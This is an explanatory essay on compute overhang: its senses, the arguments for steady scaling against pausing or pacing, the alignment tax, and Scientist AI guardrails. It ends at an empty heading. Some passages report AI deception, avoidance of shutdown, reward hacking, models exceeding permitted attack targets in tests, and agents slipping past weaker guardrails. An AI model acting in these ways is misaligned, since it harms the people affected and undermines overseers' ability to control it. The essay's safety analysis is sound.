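# Compute Overhang and the Risk of Scaling a Capable but Unsafe Method

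## What a compute overhang is

A compute overhang is a gap between the AI capability that existing computer hardware could support and the capability actually in use. It can arise when the stock of hardware keeps growing but the systems built on it do not. Suppose governments ban any AI system with more computing power than the largest one so far, and the ban lasts five years. If the stock of suitable chips doubles every year (an assumption made for easy arithmetic), it will be 32 times as large when the ban ends, while the biggest developers will still be building systems of the same size as at the start. A developer with the same share of the world's chips as before could then give its next system 32 times the computing power of its last. Without the ban, developers would have passed through 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the original computing power, with about a year to examine the systems at each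 level. Such a jump matters for AI safety because it leaves people little time to find out whether the new system is dangerous.

### Compute, training and algorithms

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity behind an AI system, and also the amount of calculation they perform, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, a computer runs through an enormous body of text or other data and gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the data. Inference is the use of the finished model, and each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took. Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) gives rough figures for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year. Training it took about $5 million of compute, and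 it could then write about 500 pages per dollar. At those prices, the cost of training would pay for 2.5 billion pages.

Developers make training runs bigger, which they call "scaling", because bigger runs have generally produced more capable models. Hardware improves over time, and researchers also find methods that get the same result from less calculation, which is called algorithmic progress. *Computing Overhang*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, gives an example from outside AI. In 2010, a council of scientific advisers to the US president reported that between 1988 and 2003 computers had become 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark production-planning problem. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

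Effective compute is E = C × A, where C is the physical compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms relative to some starting year. In the planning example, E is 1,000 × 43,000, or 43 million.

Suppose that during the five-year rule, researchers also halve the compute needed for a given result each year. Small experiments are still legal, so A rises to 32 by the end and even the capped systems improve. When the rule lapses, C also rises 32-fold, and E reaches 32 × 32 = 1,024 times its starting level. The jump is 32-fold from the systems of the day before, and about 1,000-fold from the systems that existed when the rule began. Both figures assume that methods that work in small systems also work in large ones, which isn't guaranteed. Neither figure measures capability, since 32 times the compute might bring a modest improvement at one task and the first success ever at another.

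### Hardware waiting for software

The term predates the large language models that people now usually associate with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on how quickly a human-level AI might come to far exceed humans. He and Luke Muehlhauser described the same idea in *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), where they called it "computing overhang". In their scenario, computing power keeps doubling as Moore's law predicts, while the algorithms for general intelligence prove extremely hard to find. By the time someone finds them, cheap hardware is everywhere. The AI can spread across that hardware by copying until AIs outnumber people, and each copy might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person.

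Later writers most often cite the definition of this sense in *Hardware overhang*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. There is a hardware overhang if, when programmers produce the software for a powerful AI, the world already has enough computers to run many copies of it. A great many copies can then probably run as soon as the first one does. AI Impacts also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive to run and stays rare for a while. This sense can be called "running overhang", since the spare hardware is for running copies.

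In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's session on Bostrom's chapter, one participant doubted that there would be spare hardware, since developers would already have used it on the way to human-level AI if it was cheap and helpful. That is a fair objection to the 2014 story, but it has less force against the version that has since replaced it, in which the spare hardware is the cluster that trained the model. The developer uses all of that hardware for training, but training takes so much more compute than inference that the same chips can then run an enormous number of copies. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), which prefers the AI Impacts definition and takes it to match the original use, estimates that there would be millions of copies if something like today's language models reaches human level. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware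 overhang”?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the same mechanism.

### Training runs that could quickly be larger

By 2023 many people were using "compute overhang" to mean something else. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023) suggests, as the best candidate for a standard definition, that there is a compute overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This is a training overhang, the kind that the five-year rule produces. It depends on how much hardware a single developer uses and how much it could use if it wanted to. As Stein-Perlman pointed out in the comments on the post, the world's total supply of chips is not the relevant quantity for a forecast or a decision.

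A training overhang can exist without any government ban. Jones thought in July 2020 that the world was in one. By his very rough count, Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent about $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so they could easily afford to spend a billion dollars or more on a model 100 times the size of GPT-3. He thought they had not done so because their executives did not yet take language models seriously as a business. A commenter on his post argued more specifically that Google's AI groups did not believe scale alone would make simple methods much more capable, whereas OpenAI had staked the company on the belief that it would. Jones's definition of an overhang includes this kind of ignorance, since people have been able to build transformative AI for quite some time before somebody realises it.

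This sense of the term depends on how quickly a developer can scale up, so a developer with plenty of money but no way to get the chips has little training overhang. Jones went through the inputs that money cannot buy in a few months. GPT-3 had taken about 500 chip-years, around 1% of what Nvidia, the main supplier, sold to data centres in a quarter. Several companies scaling up a hundredfold at once could therefore exhaust the supply. Connecting 500,000 chips is also a very different engineering problem from connecting 500, and Jones did not claim to know how hard it was.

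Both senses so far concern C, the physical compute, but other people use the term for a possible leap in A. The LessWrong entry defines a computing overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's post, one participant divided this idea into overhang before and after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do what human minds can do. The question before AGI is whether researchers might find an algorithm that achieves it before anyone has scaled training to the largest attainable size. The question after AGI is how much more intelligence the first such system could get from the same training compute by improving its own software.

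### Capability left unused in finished models

A trained model can also have an elicitation gap, which is capability that the model already has but that prompting, tools or further training have not yet drawn out. For instance, users found that some language models do much better at arithmetic problems if the prompt asks them to write out the intermediate steps, even though the model itself is unchanged. Closing an elicitation gap requires no new data centre and often very little money.

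Engineers also know about some capabilities that products or users don't use. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Product Overhang* (2026), Boris Cherny of the AI company Anthropic used that term in 2026 for the difference between what a leading model can do and what current products get out of it. OpenAI prefers the term "capability overhang". OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), also from January, defines it slightly differently, as the gap between what the systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them.

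OpenAI tried to measure the first of these by counting the text that its models generate while reasoning towards an answer, as a proxy for how demanding users' requests are. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of this reasoning as the median user, and the average OpenAI employee used fifteen times as much. Among companies' active paying users, 19% had never tried the data-analysis tool. These figures show that use is very uneven, but not how much the median user would gain by using the tools as heavy users do. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it does not capture the most that the tools could do. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* adds that the warning is also advertising, and that the technology may not be ready for use everywhere.

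A gap in use is different from a gap in training compute, and either can change without the other. People in a country may barely use their AI subscriptions while its largest developers train at the limit of their hardware.

### One word, several meanings

Stein-Perlman asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, which he thought was a useless concept. Very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good algorithms, so the claim is uninformative without an assumption about how good the algorithms are. He recommended avoiding the term or defining it at every use.

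It matters which sense of "compute overhang" people mean, because the senses can give opposite answers to the same question. Suppose a chip analyst and a safety researcher disagree about whether a decade of rapid scaling has left the AI industry with a large overhang. The analyst says it hasn't, because developers fill every new data centre in the month it opens and none of them could do a training run ten times larger this year. The researcher says the overhang is enormous and that scaling created it, because the clusters are now so big that the first human-level model will run as a million copies from the start. They may agree on all the facts about chips and spending. But the analyst means a training overhang and the researcher means a running overhang, and rapid scaling shrinks the first while enlarging the second. If they go on to argue about whether faster scaling makes the world safer,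 they won't make progress until one of them notices that they are using the term differently.

### Why a gap makes change volatile

With any of these gaps, the jump is already possible. In ordinary growth, a much more capable system requires new factories, power lines and data centres, which take years to build and which outsiders can see under construction. In a training overhang, the hardware already exists and only a decision, a permission or an idea is missing. Any of those can come in an afternoon, although the training run itself still takes weeks or months.

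A single actor can also set off the jump. Suppose ten developers have enough hardware, and each has a 5% chance of deciding to use it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead that year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real developers watch one another, so their decisions aren't fully independent. Shared rules might hold them all back, and one defection might lead the rest to follow within weeks. But the average developer's caution is a poor guide to what happens, because the timing depends on the least cautious one. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford enough hardware.

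Finally, nobody can observe the size of the jump beforehand. Developers can extrapolate from smaller models, but the intermediate systems that would test the extrapolation do not exist. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, is a mild example, though its gap was in elicitation and product design. In the discussion of Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post about training models on human ratings of their answers, one participant attributed the chatbot's impact to a big mismatch between what people thought language models could do and what they could do. The participant thought this mismatch was bound to close eventually, probably by the release of GPT-4, but its closing still surprised most of the world.

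The sharpness of a jump after a halt would depend on what else the halt held back. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024) predicts a spike mainly if the halt suppressed a single input, such as hardware production, while everything else continued at the same speed.

A compute overhang poses a dilemma when the method that could close it gets far more capability out of the available hardware than the safer alternatives, but nobody knows how to control the systems it produces. If developers hold the method back, chips keep accumulating, and whoever uses it later gets a bigger jump in capability. If they scale it as far as the hardware allows, the overhang disappears, but an unsafe system is out in the world. Some people would scale steadily so that the overhang never gets large. Others would improve the safer methods until they can compete, or limit both training and hardware.

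## The case for steady scaling to keep the gap small

People who favour steady scaling want AI capability to stay close to what current hardware allows. They expect chips to keep improving whether or not anyone trains larger systems on them, and expect someone to eventually use any potential that others leave unused. They also think people cope better with many small advances than with one large one. So they would rather scale a capable method early than hold it back.

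### Growing hardware and small steps

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the performance per dollar of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train most AI, doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued through a pause in AI development, systems would run at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Governments would struggle to stop hardware from improving, because consumer electronics and scientific work also depend on GPUs, and most proposals for a pause in 2023 didn't include such a measure. A reader's comment on the AI Impacts blog suggests why a pause might affect AI differently from other technologies. In many fields, progress is limited by research into the technology itself, so a halt to research doesn't build up potential for a later jump.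 The limit in AI may be compute, which gets cheaper even when AI research stops.

This premise holds better for the price of chips than for their number. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. Demand from AI companies drove this growth, and manufacturers could respond so fast because they were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games. A long halt would remove much of the AI companies' demand, so the stock of hardware would probably grow more slowly than it has lately.

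The main reason to expect that somebody will use the spare hardware is competition. Belrose thinks each country would gain so much from powerful AI, economically and militarily, that some would refuse to join a pause or would cheat on it. Cheating also gets easier over time, as chips get cheaper and smaller. Belrose doesn't find the international ban on chemical weapons an encouraging precedent, because AI would be far more useful to an army than poison gas.

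*Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argues that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Belrose describes the benefit for safety researchers as a feedback loop, in which they watch what a system does, choose a correction and apply it before the problem gets worse. If each system is only modestly more powerful than the last, researchers can also use well-tested systems of the previous generation to help check the new one. After a large jump, the new system may be much smarter than the researchers and all the AIs they trust.

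The case for steady scaling assumes that failures show up at each step and that people survive them. If there is a threshold of capability beyond which nobody can correct a system, scaling in small steps still crosses it. Developers who scale steadily also keep using an unsafe method the whole time, betting that they will repair it faster than it becomes dangerous.

### Why a costlier first system leaves less room for a jump

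Paul Christiano applied this reasoning to a technique he had helped develop, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, usually by choosing which of two they prefer. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Christiano worked on this at OpenAI from 2017. Some people in the safety community later objected that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, and so brings dangerous capabilities closer.

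Christiano replies in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer. He argues that progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once people realised their mistake. The abrupt progress would come from closing an elicitation gap, the difference between what a model can do and what people have got it to do. Training on human judgements costs little compared with the original training, so whoever does it first can close much of the gap at once. Christiano thought that developers were certain to adopt RLHF eventually, and he called it "deeply unstable" to hope that nobody would think of it. Someone could accept that and still think a few years' delay would have been worthwhile.

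He argues similarly that if campaigners slow the growth of spending on training runs, developers will later scale up faster, from a lower starting point. He would much rather transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion.

Proponents of steady scaling can want the first transformative system to be expensive and also want developers to spend more now, because both leave less room for a sudden jump once the system works. Suppose that the most any developer could raise for a single training run is $100 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the first transformative system costs $1 billion, investors will see what is possible, and developers can make the next run a hundred times larger simply by spending more. If it costs $10 billion, they can go up only tenfold before they have to wait for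 cheaper chips or better algorithms. If computation is ten times cheaper in the $1 billion case, spending $100 billion on running the system also buys ten times as many copies as in the $10 billion case. An expensive run is also harder to hide. In his essay, Altman calls it lucky that AGI seems to need huge amounts of compute, since the world will then know who is working on it.

Steady scaling leaves less time to prepare. Transformative AI gets cheaper only because hardware and algorithms improve while spending stays low. If hardware improves at Belrose's doubling time and researchers halve the compute needed for a given result each year, as in the five-year example, effective compute per dollar doubles 1.4 times a year and the price falls tenfold in about 2.4 years. So people in the $10 billion world have a little over two years less to prepare, but the jump they face is one-tenth the size.

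Christiano is willing to make that trade because he expects researchers to do the great majority of effective safety work with systems that are much closer to being dangerous, so he places little value on years without them. Researchers could use such systems to study real cases of reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what people wanted, or of deceptive alignment, where it behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim. Even so, he claimed only that these effects offset most of the benefit of slowing down by avoiding RLHF. Someone who expects more from theoretical work, or from slow political preparation, has good reason to prefer the extra two years.

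The price has moved in the direction he wanted. According to Second Thoughts, a leading model in 2026 costs billions of dollars, and only five companies have been able to spend that much.

### When short timelines shrink the gap

In a 2023 essay, Altman uses the overhang to argue for building AGI soon. He writes that AGI could come soon or late, and that the takeoff from the first AGI to much more powerful successors could be slow or fast. He reports that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". Short timelines seemed to them to make coordination easier, and to make a slow takeoff more likely because there would be less of a compute overhang.

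Readers on LessWrong had trouble with the second reason. In the thread *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, one pointed out that developers still had plenty of room to increase their use of compute, so if AGI came very soon, there would seem to be a large overhang. Another took Altman to be imagining a delay in which people stopped working on AGI for ten years and hardware improved so much that a small cluster or even a laptop might run it.

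The two readers were talking about different gaps. An early AGI has a smaller running overhang than a late one because hardware is still expensive. Its training overhang depends on why it came early. If developers got there by spending nearly all the money they could raise, they have little left to scale up further. If they got there with a clever algorithm in a $100 million run, they could increase spending a thousandfold before reaching the $100 billion ceiling, which is a worse version of Christiano's $1 billion world. GPT-4, which OpenAI released the month after Altman's essay, cost roughly $100 million, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion*. So the overhang argument supported larger training runs in 2023, but not every way of getting to AGI sooner.

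The claim about coordination is weaker. One commenter on the essay thought that the release of ChatGPT had shortened timelines and made coordination harder by greatly intensifying the race between companies. Altman did write in his plan, though, that it may at some point be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast their training compute grows, and that they will probably need to slow down together at critical junctures.

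### What a badly made pause would store up

Belrose's essay is mainly about the pause that governments would actually impose, rather than an ideal one. Belrose expects it to restrict software but not hardware, and to apply in only some countries. Political pressure would build as the other countries caught up, and governments would then probably lift the pause quickly or haphazardly, causing a jump like the one after the five-year ban. Lifting it gradually would help but wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the hardware that developers could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause.

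One commenter on Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* agreed that a fast takeoff becomes more likely if governments stop AI development temporarily and then remove all limits. But the commenter disagreed with Belrose about whether international limits on dangerous models are impossible or merely undesirable. Belrose later made both objections, answering that a global pause is unlikely and that the world government needed to enforce one would risk permanent tyranny.

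Two of Belrose's points weaken the essay's argument that a pause would end in a sudden jump in capabilities. Belrose assumes that AI would keep advancing in countries outside the pause, at a somewhat reduced pace. Researchers there could then study the intermediate systems, and the more development moved abroad, the less sudden the end of the pause would be for the world as a whole. Belrose also argues that a fast takeoff is unlikely by default because the returns to training compute diminish fairly sharply. The same diminishing returns would soften the effect of 16 times the hardware. Belrose can reply that even a partly discontinuous advance is much riskier than a smooth one. That seems right, but the danger would still be smaller than the 16-fold increase suggests.

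Before GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. Belrose also thinks their mostly theoretical work did very little good and may have done harm. This supports Christiano's view that researchers learn more from capable systems. But the period before GPT-3 is a poor model of a pause, because researchers in a pause that began in 2023 could still have studied GPT-4.

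How much the overhang argument matters depends on Belrose's further belief that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from fast takeoffs. Someone who thinks a smooth advance is also likely to end badly can accept the whole argument and still want to stop scaling.

### If the developer also builds the chips

In February 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. GZERO Media's *Sam Altman’s wish on a $7 trillion star* quotes an analyst who pointed out that this was more than the size of the entire semiconductor industry. Altman was unlikely to get it, but Lovely's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* noted that even 1% of the sum would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. A year earlier,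 Altman had wanted AGI soon because hardware was accumulating, and this plan would have made it accumulate faster.

Altman's public answer to critics didn't address this. He told them that they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why it would fail (Daniel, 2024, *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*). He didn't give up the ambition either, and said that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Citi analysts priced the 26 gigawatts of computing in OpenAI's deals with three chipmakers at about $50 billion per gigawatt (cited by Nenni in *OpenAI would have to spend over $1 trillion*).

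All this is fair evidence about Altman, who had a direct opportunity to act on his worry about overhang and did the opposite. A commenter on the 2023 essay had already suspected him of rationalising what he wanted to do anyway. Astral Codex Ten concluded more mildly that OpenAI was genuinely interested in safety, but only as far as was compatible with scaling as fast as possible. Altman may also have changed his mind, and Lovely invited him to say so. None of this makes the argument wrong, since Christiano and Belrose defend it on grounds that don't depend on Altman's sincerity.

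But the chip plan exposes a gap in the reasoning, because a small overhang ensures slow progress only if the chip supply grows slowly. As Astral Codex Ten restates the argument, developers should build the most capable AI that current chips allow, because AI can then grow no faster than the chip supply, "which naturally grows pretty slowly". The post says the world's computing capacity doubles every 1.5 years, which means it grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If a giant investment multiplied the supply by ten in two years, a developer that used every new chip at once would have no training overhang at any point, yet its compute would grow by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

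More chips also enlarge the running overhang. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as separate overhangs, and concludes that people can reduce one only by increasing the others. If AGI is near, more investment can greatly raise the maximum speed of takeoff, because developers can run more AI researchers at the start of it. The model is simple, and more useful for the direction of the effect than for its size. This objection still allows the claim that capability should stay close to the chip supply, however large that supply is. But that claim is not a reason to increase the supply, and people who fear abrupt change have a reason not to.

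### Steady scaling and the calls for pacing

In 2026, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued for continuing AI development rather than pausing it. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to his essay, lists a minimal compute overhang among Leicht's reasons for thinking that AI was going well. There is some support for that point. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, which would leave few chips idle.

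The reply to Leicht dismisses the point on the grounds that progress will accelerate far more when AI systems take over AI research from humans. If so, hardware is the smaller source of abrupt change. But the two are connected, because automated researchers need chips. In the comments, Leicht added that a pause would badly hurt the AI companies and push some of their compute into other uses. Meanwhile, he said, motivated actors would look for different routes to advanced AI, perhaps ones meant to avoid notice. The next attempt might then depend less on the large international supply chain that makes today's development visible.

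Developers then began asking for a slower pace. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among developers in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with China. Altman supported him. Amodei's evidence that companies were not fully in control included the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is roughly how the feedback loop is supposed to work, with systems misbehaving before they can do irreparable damage and their developers taking notice. But President Trump rejected a slowdown because China might catch up, and Beijing called the proposal fearmongering, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing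 The Frontier'*.

Some people who value smooth progress now use it as an argument for slowing down. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues that "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still thinks it is a blunder to halt and then resume in a worse position, but he considers pacing different because it means going faster when institutions are ready and slower when they are not. He also thinks AI already moves too fast for them. If he is right, scaling in step with the available hardware no longer keeps the steps small enough. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, is more suspicious of AI companies' motives. He accepts that they may be sincere, but notes that a slower pace would also give them time to reduce overhangs caused by advances in their own models.

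Pacing can create a training overhang of its own, whose size depends on the design. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers shift compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In their example, a company cuts the share for capabilities research from 64% to 19%. The company would still have the chips, so it could quickly reverse the change and multiply its research compute by about 3.4. Because the limit is a share of total compute, that factor stays the same however long the limit lasts and however many chips the company adds. The five-year ban on larger systems instead fixed an absolute size, so the factor reached 32 and would have doubled with every further year.

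## The case for advancing capabilities so that safer methods can compete

Some researchers would rather replace an unsafe method with a safer one than scale the unsafe method and repair it along the way. A safer method protects people only if developers use it, so these researchers want it to be good enough that few developers are tempted to use the unsafe one. Making it that good often requires capability research, even though these researchers are worried about AI.

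Suppose two companies sell bookkeeping agents to businesses. One company's agent asks a person to approve each step and takes a week to do the monthly accounts, while the other's works alone and finishes in an afternoon. Most customers will buy the faster agent unless they have already had a bad experience with it. Its seller then has more revenue to spend on chips and trains a better agent. The careful company can keep to its principles, but its method will matter less each year.

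Laws can change this outcome. Governments require cars, medicines and aircraft to be safer even when this raises prices or reduces performance, so a safer method doesn't have to win on the open market. But a rule that costs companies 5% is much easier to pass and enforce than one that costs them 90%, particularly if other countries haven't adopted it. Even people who would rely on the law therefore have a reason to want the safer method's disadvantage to be small.

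### The alignment tax

Researchers call this disadvantage the alignment tax, meaning the extra cost or lost capability that comes from building a system the safer way. In a 2019 talk, *Current Work in AI Alignment*, Christiano divided the possible responses into paying the tax and doing technical work to reduce it. Developers might pay it because they care about the risk, or because a law or an agreement requires them to.

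One convenient measure of the tax is the share of compute a developer effectively gives up by using the safer method. If the tax is t, the safer method needs 1/(1 − t) times as much compute as the unsafe one for the same capability. At 0%, it needs no extra compute, and even a selfish developer would be happy to use it. At 50%, it needs twice the compute. If effective compute per dollar doubles 1.4 times a year, as in the earlier comparison of a $1 billion and a $10 billion system, a developer using the safer method is then eight or nine months behind one using the unsafe method. At 90%, the safer method needs ten times the compute and the lag is about 2.4 years. At 100%, no amount of compute is enough, either because nobody knows how to build a safe system or because an unsafe system can carry out some plans that a safe one can't.

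Any method that keeps people involved in decisions will probably have a tax above 0%, since people are slower and more expensive than software. A method's tax also varies by task. It might be 5% for summarising documents and 100% for running a company unsupervised.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every external use in which the model operates tools, "with significant compute cost". A competitor that skipped the monitoring could use that compute to serve more customers.

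The alignment tax can also be negative. Developers adopted RLHF largely because it made their products better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the company's most intelligent and most aligned. In one test, OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

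An outside test had the opposite result. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulation, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the victim gets from someone else. Both results may be correct, since the tasks were different and OpenAI had designed its test in response to the Hugging Face hack, a failure it had strong reasons to fix. But together they make it hard to claim that this model got safer overall as it got more capable.

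### Why a lower tax takes capability research

In the same 2019 talk, Christiano described two ways of reducing the tax. Researchers can work out how to align the algorithms that developers already use, or they can improve algorithms that are easier to align until they compete. Christiano's own research has mostly started from the most powerful current technique and looked for an aligned version with only a small tax. When others improve the underlying technique, the aligned version improves too, so safety researchers don't have to improve algorithms faster than the rest of the industry.

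If researchers can't make the current technique safe without making it uncompetitive, they need a different method. It will start far behind, because thousands of engineers have spent years tuning chips, software and data for the existing one. To catch up, researchers have to improve how fast the new method learns, how well it uses data and how cheaply it runs. This is ordinary capability research, and much of what they discover will be useful to people with no interest in safety.

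Safety techniques for current models also depend on general ability. If one AI checks another's work, improving the checker means making it more capable. If safety depends on a model writing out its reasoning for people to inspect, researchers can reduce the extra computation this requires by teaching the model to reach good answers in fewer steps, which product teams also want.

People often cite solar power as a precedent. Concern for the environment helped motivate decades of research and subsidies, and the cost of solar panels fell from about $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than 30 cents. Sceptics doubt that the subsidies caused most of the fall, and solar power still supplies only a small share of the world's energy. Solar power also differs from AI in an important way, because cheaper solar panels don't make coal plants more efficient, whereas better ways of training AI usually help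 safe and unsafe methods alike.

### Two methods in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the most compute anyone can put into a training run is 10²⁷ FLOP, and that a safer method needs ten times as much compute as an unsafe one to reach the same capability, which is a 90% tax. If the largest run with the safer method has used 10²⁶ FLOP, the best system in use is only as capable as one trained with the unsafe method on 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone who switched to the unsafe method and used all the available compute would gain as much capability as that method gains from a hundredfold increase in compute, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

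The hundredfold jump is the product of two factors of ten. One comes from compute that the safer method hasn't used yet, and developers can remove it by scaling that method as far as the hardware allows. The other comes from the tax, and scaling doesn't remove it.

Suppose researchers reduce the tax to 50%, so that the safer method needs twice as much compute as the unsafe one instead of ten times as much. Along the way, they make discoveries that triple the efficiency of both methods. The table measures capability by how much compute the unsafe method would have needed to reach it at the original efficiency.

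| What developers do | Capability in use | Most the unsafe method could reach | Remaining jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the safer method at 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 100-fold |
| Scale the safer method fully | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10-fold |
| Triple both methods' efficiency, cut the tax to 50% and scale the safer method fully | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2-fold |
| Scale the unsafe method fully | 10²⁷, from an unsafe system | 10²⁷ | None |

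The strategy is appealing because improving and scaling the safer method leaves only a twofold jump, and the system in use is still a safer one.

The tripling raised both methods equally, so the gap shrank from tenfold to twofold only because the tax fell. If researchers could have cut the tax without the other discoveries, the remaining jump would still be twofold, but the unsafe method could reach only 10²⁷ instead of 3 × 10²⁷. The tripling is therefore a drawback, which supporters of the strategy accept because they don't know how to lower the tax without it.

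The advance would help if the safer developer could keep it secret. It could then build a system at 1.5 × 10²⁷ while everyone else was limited to 10²⁷, even with the unsafe method. But researchers change jobs, companies publish some of their work, and competitors learn a lot just from seeing that something is possible. Keeping the advance secret for a year may still be useful if the developer has a plan for that time.

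### Why safety-minded companies build frontier models

Anthropic, itself an AI developer, has made a well-known version of this case. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues, as Christiano does, that safety researchers need very capable systems to study, and adds that some safety techniques work only on large models. The company has also argued that powerful AI is probably coming whatever it does, and that it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. A company at the frontier has a say when governments write rules, and its rivals may copy a safety practice once they see that it doesn't ruin the product.

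In the two-method model, a company at the frontier can use its lead to offset the tax. At the rate of progress assumed above, a developer a year ahead gets about 2.6 times as much effective compute as its rivals for the same money, so it can accept a tax of up to about 62% and still match them. A six-month lead covers a tax of about 38%. Anthropic says it used a lead in roughly this way in 2022, when it had trained a first version of Claude and used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

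Companies now have less of a lead to give up for safety. The AI blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the latest top models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about level on one index of general capability in November 2026. A company that is level with its closest rival falls behind as soon as it accepts any delay or loss of performance to use a safer method. It can try to get ahead first, but the rival will respond, and both will then reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

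The claim that powerful AI is coming anyway is also difficult to check. Anthropic's competitors decide how fast to go partly by watching Anthropic, so their current pace doesn't show how fast they would go if it had never existed. The claim is probably right about the direction of the industry. It is much harder to tell whether Anthropic's presence brought powerful AI forward by a month or by two years, and the case for working at the frontier depends on the answer.

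### Scientist AI as a different method

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, attributes much of the danger from AI to agency. Developers train AI to pursue goals in the world, and deceiving people or avoiding being switched off can help a system achieve almost any goal. The paper proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without trying to bring anything about. One part of it would generate theories that could account for the data and give each a probability. Another part would answer questions by weighing the theories against each other, so that its answers reflected its uncertainty.

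Bengio and his colleagues expect the method's answers to converge on the correct probabilities as it gets more compute. If they are right, fully scaling it would improve safety as well as capability. This expectation is theoretical and needs to be tested in a system the size of today's leading models.

Scientist AI's alignment tax comes mainly from its being limited to answering questions. That makes it a poor substitute for the AI that customers increasingly pay for, which acts for them, such as by writing and running software. Bengio proposes to close part of this gap by using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. The customer would then get an agent, and the tax would be the cost of running the guardrail plus the value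 of any harmless actions it blocks by mistake.

But a guardrail can judge a plan only if it can work out what the plan would do. If an agent is much better than the guardrail at finding security flaws, for example, the guardrail may classify a line of code as harmless when it lets the agent into a hospital's network. The guardrail's abilities therefore have to keep up with those of the agents it supervises, so its developers have to do capability research for as long as everyone else does. They have much less money for it. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build Scientist AI, started with about $30 million from donors, while a leading model costs billions.

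### How the strategy can fail

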